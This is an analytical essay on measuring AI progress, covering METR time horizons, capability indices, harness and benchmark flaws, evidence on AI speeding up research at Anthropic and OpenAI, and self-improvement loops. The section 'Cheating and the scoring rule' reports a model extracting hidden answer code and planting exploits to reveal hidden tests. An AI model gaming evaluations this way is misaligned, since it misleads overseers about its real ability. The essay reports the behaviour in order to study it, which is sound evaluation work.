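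OpenAI's internal figures give an idea of the difference. *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On a curve like METR's, that suggests the agents would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a little over two hours. But in March the success rates were only 23% and 13%, so the agents were improving quickly at real work too.

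In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from METR's newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

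### How an index combines benchmarks

Different models often take different tests, and some tests are much harder than others. Item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing people who sat different papers, can put them all on one scale. Epoch AI used it to build an index of mathematical ability from several benchmarks. In its model, the probability that a system answers a question correctly is:

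P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

The symbol θ stands for the system's ability, *d* for the question's difficulty, and *a* for how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is three units better has a 95% chance. If *a* is 0.3, those three extra units raise the chance to 71%, so the answer is weak evidence of which system is better. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. Researchers can then compare systems that never took the same test, provided that other systems' results link the tests.

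The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Its units have no natural meaning. Epoch scaled its mathematics index so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to make its scores comparable with the ECI's. In September 2026 Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 on the ECI. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

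An index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, because researchers can add harder ones. But it inherits any bias that its benchmarks share, including their bias towards questions a program can mark.

People also convert index scores into time horizons that nobody has measured. According to Naam, about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR tested. He reports that Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such an estimate assumes that the relationship holds well beyond the range METR could check.

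### Cheating and the scoring rule

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained.

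METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Under that rule, the model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR left those attempts out, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

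Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures probably understates its ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting them as successes overstates its skill at software engineering, though finding exploits takes a different skill. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is sensible when a test has failed, but a judgement that relies on the trend can't also be evidence that the trend continued.

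The cheating is also evidence of propensity. A time horizon of 11.3 hours does not show how the model behaved when a task was difficult. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend on the model alone.

### One model, two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps available.

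The higher score is a better estimate of Astra's capability, and the standard harness understates what the model can do. But the lower score is fairer for comparing companies or tracking progress over time. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's result on the standard harness exaggerates Astra's lead. Astra was a real advance by either score. Greg Kamradt of the foundation, quoted by OpenAI, called it the best model they had ever tested.

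METR's results also depend on the harness, though less dramatically. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reported replacing Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, a widely used alternative. On the same tasks, the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These shifts were within the confidence intervals, but the drop in o3's success rate was statistically significant, so o3 seems to have performed slightly better with Vivaria.

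The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR was understating what AI could do because it did not test models inside Claude Code or Codex, the tools that many programmers use. The post attributed much of the improvement during 2025 to better tools. METR lists both tools among the scaffolds it chooses from, so the complaint doesn't apply to every measurement. The general concern is still reasonable, because a weak scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is, but not more capable.

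### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that companies long used to show how well their models could program. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

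A test that rejects good work lowers a model's score, and memorized answers raise it. These errors are unlikely to cancel out exactly, because the first depends on the benchmark and the second on what each company put into its training data.

Broken tasks in a benchmark matter more as models improve. A model that solves 40% of the tasks still has many sound ones left to solve, but at 80%, a large share of the remaining failures may come from broken tasks. Scores can then level off while ability continues to grow.

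For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR removed 15 of its tasks and changed 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or the task was easy to cheat on. It also added 73 tasks. With the new suite, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These shifts made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though METR was looking at mostly the same models.

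### Too few long tasks

To find a model's limit, researchers need tasks that it can do and tasks that it can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little to show where its limit was. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and the confidence interval at the time ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours.

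Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Overestimating a task's human time inflates the horizons of models that solve it, and underestimating it lowers them. For these reasons, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. Even so, she thought her January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, already looked much too conservative.

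With so little data at the top, individual tasks and small decisions in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. *How to game the METR plot* observes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on dangerous skills. If so, the horizon understated the model's general ability. If a company deliberately trained a model on such contests, the horizon could overstate it.

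A saturated test mostly hides how good the best models are, but it can still show that they have passed a certain level. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, used a different set of tasks, which models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Astra solved nearly all of them, so the researchers could only place its time horizon somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. An earlier study by the same researchers, using data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, which is below even the low end of Astra's range.

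The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability at different points on the scale. METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily with task length elsewhere. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

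By Lee's figures, the best models went from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, which covers most of the easy stretch. Some of that rapid growth may come from the scale rather than the models. By the same logic, models that kept up the pace above 30 minutes were making larger gains in ability than before.

### How researchers test for a change of trend

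A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits past data more closely, whether or not the trend changed. In its study of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results not used to fit them.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, its own mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. The simplest curve was a straight line, which for METR's horizons means steady exponential growth, because Epoch used their logarithms. Others bent upwards gradually or had a single break. A hyperbolic curve reached infinity at a finite date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models.

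The researchers fitted each curve to only the earliest results and used it to predict the later ones. They then added one more result to the early set and repeated this until they had used all the data. The main score was the average size of the prediction errors over the six months after each cut-off. To see whether the top rank depended on a lucky data point, they dropped points and checked whether the ranking changed.

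On the three measures that had sped up, fitting a separate line to reasoning models gave the best predictions. Those models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly rising curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice of fit matters for forecasts because a single break followed by a straight line implies much slower progress in 2028 than a curve that keeps bending upwards.

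On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change might have gone undetected.

Tests like this are better for detecting a past speed-up than for predicting a slowdown. A process that will eventually level off can look exponential in its early stages. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a levelling-off curve to its horizons, because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. *METR Time Horizons* accepted that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold before, but expected the faster pace to end in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing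 spending on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, and couldn't do so for much longer. A curve fitted to the results up to then could not have ruled out such a slowdown.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose cybersecurity skills alarmed many people. It also scored far above the previous trend on Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic calculated how much steeper the trend had become, and the result depended heavily on where it placed the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

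A forum analysis that month used the larger number. If progress was 4.28 times as fast as usual, two months would bring about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. That is 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, at one doubling every three months. Starting from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, the analysis calculated a new horizon of 87 hours.

The calculation treated 12 hours as exact, although the confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to more than 60. It also assumed that index points and time horizons would continue to move together, and that one new model was enough to measure a slope. With the smaller speed-up of 1.86, the same method gives about 28 hours. The author read the scores off Anthropic's graph and estimated a jump of about eight points, which had previously taken roughly six months to gain. That gives two doublings, from 12 hours to 48. The post called its numbers extremely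 uncertain and said the jump was probably an outlier.

METR tested an early version of the model and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It estimated this directly from tests, without converting from an index. But METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that test suite. The top of the interval therefore didn't reliably show the limit of what the model could do, and the suite could not confirm or rule out a horizon of 87 hours.

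Gary Marcus held that the model was near trend. METR's figure of at least 16 hours is compatible with his view if the true value was close to 16 and the trend is taken to be the faster, more recent one. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours about four and a half months earlier. Doubling every three months would have raised that to about 14 hours by April, so 16 hours would have been only slightly early. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have been less than 8 hours, so the model was well ahead of that trend.

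METR could not tell from its suite which of these readings was right. An on-trend model and one several doublings ahead would both have solved most of the suite's long tasks, and the suite had too few harder tasks to tell them apart. More tasks of the same kind would have made the estimate steadier but would not have fixed this problem. To measure how far ahead the model was, METR would have needed tasks that take people several days or weeks, with measured human times.

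Later models also help test the claim, since a one-off jump and a lasting change of pace would lead to different results afterwards. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was back on the old trend, but Anthropic had probably done most of the work on it before Mythos Preview could help. By November, more evidence was available. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that a single jump at Mythos no longer fitted the data once Anthropic's unreleased models were included, and METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up drew on those models. This favours a lasting change over a one-off jump, at least at Anthropic and on the kind of task its index covers. It does not support the 4.28-fold slope behind the 87-hour estimate, which is steeper than even the top of METR's interval.

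## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a trend from a period when people did the research themselves. If AI systems now do a useful share of that research, each better system shortens the wait for the next one, and progress will be faster than the trend suggests. The trend is still a fair guide if AI systems help only slightly, or if something other than labour limits the research. Two people who agree about every benchmark score so far can still disagree by decades about when later advances will arrive, because they disagree about how much AI is speeding up the research.

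Suppose a company's pace of progress doubled this year. If it stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again every year, they will bring 28 years' worth (4 + 8 + 16). The two cases look identical in the first year. Cotra assumed that the speed-up compounds when she extrapolated to superintelligence within a year.

### METR's study of Anthropic

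METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's list, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, this data included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. The researchers also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

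The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained on that index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at its earlier rate. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

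Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it was apparently not unanimous.

The range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval doesn't account for some doubts. For example, METR warned that the index favours easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 30% faster than Anthropic's was then, the factor of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.5. METR also said it could be underestimating the acceleration, since automating more research tasks might speed up progress further.

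METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace rose by 100%, AI supplied 80 percentage points of that increase, and without AI the company would be working at 1.2 times its old rate. If the pace rose by only 30%, AI supplied 24 points.

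METR reached this guess partly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but it had also done so before October 2025, and steady growth cannot explain a change of pace. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a new store of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that none of them accounts for why it has lasted.

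That argument works better against a single breakthrough than against inputs that keep growing. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that much of the speed-up seems to come from Anthropic putting in money and other resources faster. They did not determine how much AI contributed. Their finding doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company also spends money on staff, data and experiments. Some of the spending goes to AI agents, so the same dollar can count as an input in one analysis and as AI assistance in the other.

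The trend steepened around October 2025, before Anthropic had its most capable research assistants. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Either those other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, which would have kept the pace near double, or they persisted and the pace should have kept rising during 2026. A single average for the whole period cannot show which happened.

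Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The study therefore describes a company whose researchers have much better tools, and it is an open question how much such tools can speed up research.

### Conclusions without the evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on removed information, which they did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish, the co-founder who responded for Anthropic, accepted in ETV Bharat that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive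 and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

An outsider is left with something like expert testimony, but there are good reasons to give it weight. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. METR was also open about what was missing. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the reviewers needed data strong enough to change their minds.

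But METR depends on companies for access, which they can refuse. Mother Jones reports that this dependence had already led critics to question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic, and that the selective release of data especially frustrated them. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much".

METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one, which is a fair reading because METR found the hidden evidence more informative than the published evidence. But informative evidence can still be ambiguous, and other experts might have interpreted it differently. Sceptics have no better grounds for assuming that the hidden evidence would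 support their view.

To take invented numbers, suppose METR would name AI as the main cause 80% of the time if it was, and 30% of the time if it wasn't, because the data are hard to interpret. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.7, so someone who thought it 50% likely that AI was the main cause should move to about 73% after hearing METR name it. Because the data aren't public, other researchers can't analyse them and change that estimate by agreeing or disagreeing.

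Outsiders can reasonably conclude that people with unusual access found an acceleration and had no obvious wish to find one, but they can't check how METR arrived at 80% or whether a different comparison period would change the answer.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a summary can leave out. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of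 1.3.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic set it as a warning threshold. Cotra explains that, under the company's policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

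In a stock-market filing on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it might soon reach the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that by 10 November the company was treating the threshold as reached. Under the policy, an expectation is enough, and Playtech attributes the decision to a reassessment of what future models might do, so the change does not confirm that the measured pace had doubled. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed. Unless that report includes some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's, outsiders will not be able to check this analysis either.

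### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published much more of its data. According to its 18 November update, its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Results varied widely around that average, depending on the task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing software to run finished models, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

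Because of these differences, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If monitoring made up a tenth of their work and the difficult software the rest, they would succeed about 30% of the time. With equal amounts of each, they would succeed 52% of the time. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models got better, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But people also tend to give harder work to an assistant they have come to trust, which could hide some of the improvement.

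OpenAI's researchers also use agents far more than they used to. The typical researcher's agents went from a combined 4 hours of activity a day to about 46, iXBT reports, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four at once. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year per researcher.

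But this measures the inputs to research. OpenAI had cautioned in September that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so its overall pace would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments. The best available measure of output is OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, on which the company's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the best models since late 2024.

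### Why the two companies' results differ

The factors of 1.9 and 1.17 come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas the OpenAI figure comes from comparing one company with the best models from all companies.

In April, Anthropic calculated that it had been gaining 15.5 points a year on its index before Claude Opus 4.5. At 1.9 times that rate, it would now be gaining about 29. OpenAI's starting rate was 14 points a year, and its recent rate is 16. The two starting rates are close, so most of the gap comes from the recent pace. The comparison is rough, because a point on Anthropic's index may not be worth the same as a point on OpenAI's.

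Counting unreleased models differently can explain only part of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.7 without the newest unreleased models, and even at that rate Anthropic would gain about 26 points a year. If OpenAI's figure leaves out its strongest unreleased models, including them would narrow the gap, but OpenAI would need a very large jump to close it.

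The choice of index could matter more. OpenAI has also published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (lower is better). The figures Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The capability index shows almost none of this acceleration.

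Perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and Mowshowitz thinks almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from that later training. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat either company's index as the speed of AI research in general.

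The companies also differ. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. Using methods that others had already shown to work probably explains some of the early gains. It is a less convincing explanation for the latest models, which Rodriguez describes as better than any the public has seen, because there is no obvious leader left to copy. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, partly because existing employees switched to it from other work.

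Anthropic probably did speed up more than OpenAI, although a difference between the indices may exaggerate the gap. This is some evidence against the view that AI assistance is enough to double a company's pace, since OpenAI's researchers also rely on it heavily. However, the effect of that assistance may not show up in OpenAI's index yet. Much of the growth in its use at OpenAI is very recent, and work that agents did in October could not have improved models finished in the summer. If this delay explains the gap, OpenAI's index should begin to rise faster during 2027.

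### How well people judge their own speed

Researchers may misjudge how much AI helps them, though asking them seems simpler than any of this. In a 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers, METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut the time by 20%.

The trial is now mainly useful as evidence of how well developers judge their own productivity, because the AI tools it tested are long out of date. METR repeated the work with newer models, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that these do speed developers up. But METR had trouble measuring by how much. Developers who depend on AI may refuse to join a study that could forbid it, or may hold back the tasks where it helps most. Results from the remaining developers and tasks then understate the benefit,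 and this problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful.

As trials become harder to run, much of the recent evidence consists of people's own estimates. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools in early 2026, and the median respondent said the tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's *Featured Research* page says there are reasons to doubt the size of the gain.

The 12-fold gain in Anthropic's informal staff polls is far higher, and The Indian Express notes that it was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. An earlier fourfold figure, for the first Mythos model, had drawn criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question was and how long people had spent answering it, and called on Anthropic to state its own view precisely.

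A simple model shows what the 12-fold figure would imply. Suppose the pace of research depends on labour and computing power, each raised to some power:

pace = labour^a × computing power^(1−a)

If *a* is 0.5, then 12 times as much effective labour makes research about 3.5 times as fast with the same computing power. That is more than METR's highest plausible figure of 3. For research to be twice as fast, *a* would have to be about 0.28, meaning that labour matters much less than computing power. Alternatively, the staff were less than 12 times as productive. If *a* is 0.5, four times as much effective labour is enough to double the speed of research. Both explanations could be partly right, and neither is a reason to treat the poll as a measure of the company's speed.

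OpenAI surveyed 101 research employees about what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power, according to iXBT. If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, then six people with agents are about as useful as ten without, a gain of 1.67 times. People have more trouble exaggerating when they have to say what they would give up. But the sacrifice was hypothetical, and a team that has reorganised its work around agents would struggle for three months without them even if it had worked well before it adopted them.

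### What eight times as much code implies

Lines of code can be counted without relying on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much coding agents increase a researcher's overall output. Coding is only part of the job, so writing eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research. But if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone more than double output. He presented this as his own opinion, noted that others at METR disagreed, and said that Claude had checked the mathematics but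 no other person had.

Suppose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and a researcher used to spend half their time on each. If coding no longer took any time, the researcher could do twice as much of the other work, which would use only twice as much code. For code to rise eightfold under this rule, coding would have to have taken seven-eighths of the researcher's time originally, which is implausible. So either research can make good use of extra code without more of everything else, or much of the extra code adds little.

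If extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, output might equal the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work. Eight times the code, with other work unchanged, would then give 2.8 times the output. But if each new line is worth only a quarter as much as an old one, eight times the code is worth only twice as much, and output is 1.4 times what it was.

Critics who replied to Kwa argued roughly that when code is quick to write, people use it to test ideas they would once have dismissed, and they find good ideas about as often as before. The extra tests have some value, but less than those people thought worth running when each took days of work. The critics seem right that this weakens the inference. Kwa's calculation depends mostly on the assumption of equal quality, which even Anthropic doesn't accept. Eightfold growth still makes a negligible effect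 hard to believe, but it is compatible with a gain of well under twofold.

### What a self-sustaining loop requires

Even if AI assistance did double the pace of AI development, that could be a one-time gain. The process would sustain itself only if each improvement made the next one come at least as quickly, without people adding ever more staff and computing power.

AI can make research many times faster only if it does nearly all of the work. If people must still do half of it at their old speed, and each part has to wait for the other, research can become at most twice as fast, however good AI gets at the rest. If they do a tenth, the limit is ten times. OpenAI's specialists said that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some who work on pretraining had developed a few solutions jointly with the company's coding agent. Staff thought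 they were still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, but one of them was not at all confident that this would last.

Worried observers expect this limit to disappear soon. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Leading most projects is easier than working without people, and the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate. Those tasks would also matter most, because they would limit how fast the rest of the research could go.

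Full automation would still not guarantee a runaway, because good ideas tend to become harder to find. Economists describe this with a number, *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in quality each time researchers double the total amount of research ever done. If AI does all the research on a fixed supply of computing power, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per day, then each doubling of quality takes

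2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, the factor is about 0.71. A first doubling that takes 12 months leads to a second in 8.5 months and a third in 6, and the process speeds up until it reaches some physical limit. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 0.5, the second takes 24 months and the third 48, so progress slows down even though nobody is needed to do the work.

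Anthropic's acceleration does not show which of these cases applies. The company was using more training compute every year, so its record mixes the effects of better research and more hardware. Researchers would have to separate these effects to estimate *r*, and the data they would need are the sort that Anthropic regards as most sensitive. Mowshowitz reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, said much of the acceleration appears to come from using computing power more efficiently. This gives some support to those who expect a strong loop, because a loop with a fixed supply of hardware would need gains of this kind.

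Reliability also matters more when AI works alone. Naam found slow growth in the length of task OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success, even though they were succeeding more often on tasks of several hours. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a ten-step project without an error only 11% of the time. Today people catch many of the mistakes. Agents could catch some too, particularly where a program can check the result, but TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can still contain errors that take a lot of human correction.

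Naam's finding is a real problem for the claim that a loop is already under way, because such a loop would have to operate through AI research. But the finding covers only a few months at one company, OpenAI, and METR found the acceleration elsewhere. Naam says he used little Anthropic data because Anthropic has released less detailed figures than OpenAI.

A loop could also run short of data or of computing power for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Erdil's main doubt is about these limits, but outsiders can't compare his reasoning with METR's because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

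## From test scores to harm in the world

Faster research would give AI companies more capable systems, but a system causes harm only when it acts on something outside the test, such as a bank, a hospital or a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor think this step is slow and that people can control it. Their critics reply that a small group, or one company's internal system, could do great damage before the rest of society adopts AI.

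### The "normal technology" argument

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a normal technology in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from research to social change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law. Narayanan's slides on the paper use an AI code editor as an example of a product and people creating their own simple apps as an example of early adoption. A better model may improve the editor quickly,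 but a company that wants to rely on it still has to change how its staff write, check and approve software.

Electricity shows how long this can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, factories became only slightly more productive by using electric motors. Productivity rose more when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

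The need for safety causes further delay. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better technology allows more driving, which provides better data. But that loop took over two decades, because every round had to be safe enough for real roads. Mistakes can also stay hidden until a product is in use. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a hospital wouldn't know in time for the prediction to be useful.

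If the later stages set the pace, a sudden improvement in methods need not cause a sudden change in society. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) therefore advises readers not to change their view of the normal-technology thesis because of one disappointing model or one breakthrough. By that standard, METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace is weak evidence against the thesis, because it concerns methods.

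### Capability without reliability

A system can be able to do a task without doing it reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap and consider it a major barrier to useful AI agents. An agent that books the right flight nine times in ten would do well on many tests, but a travel company using it would have to compensate about one in ten customers.

Both men helped to measure the gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The study examined whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools, whether its confidence matches its success, and how much harm its failures cause.

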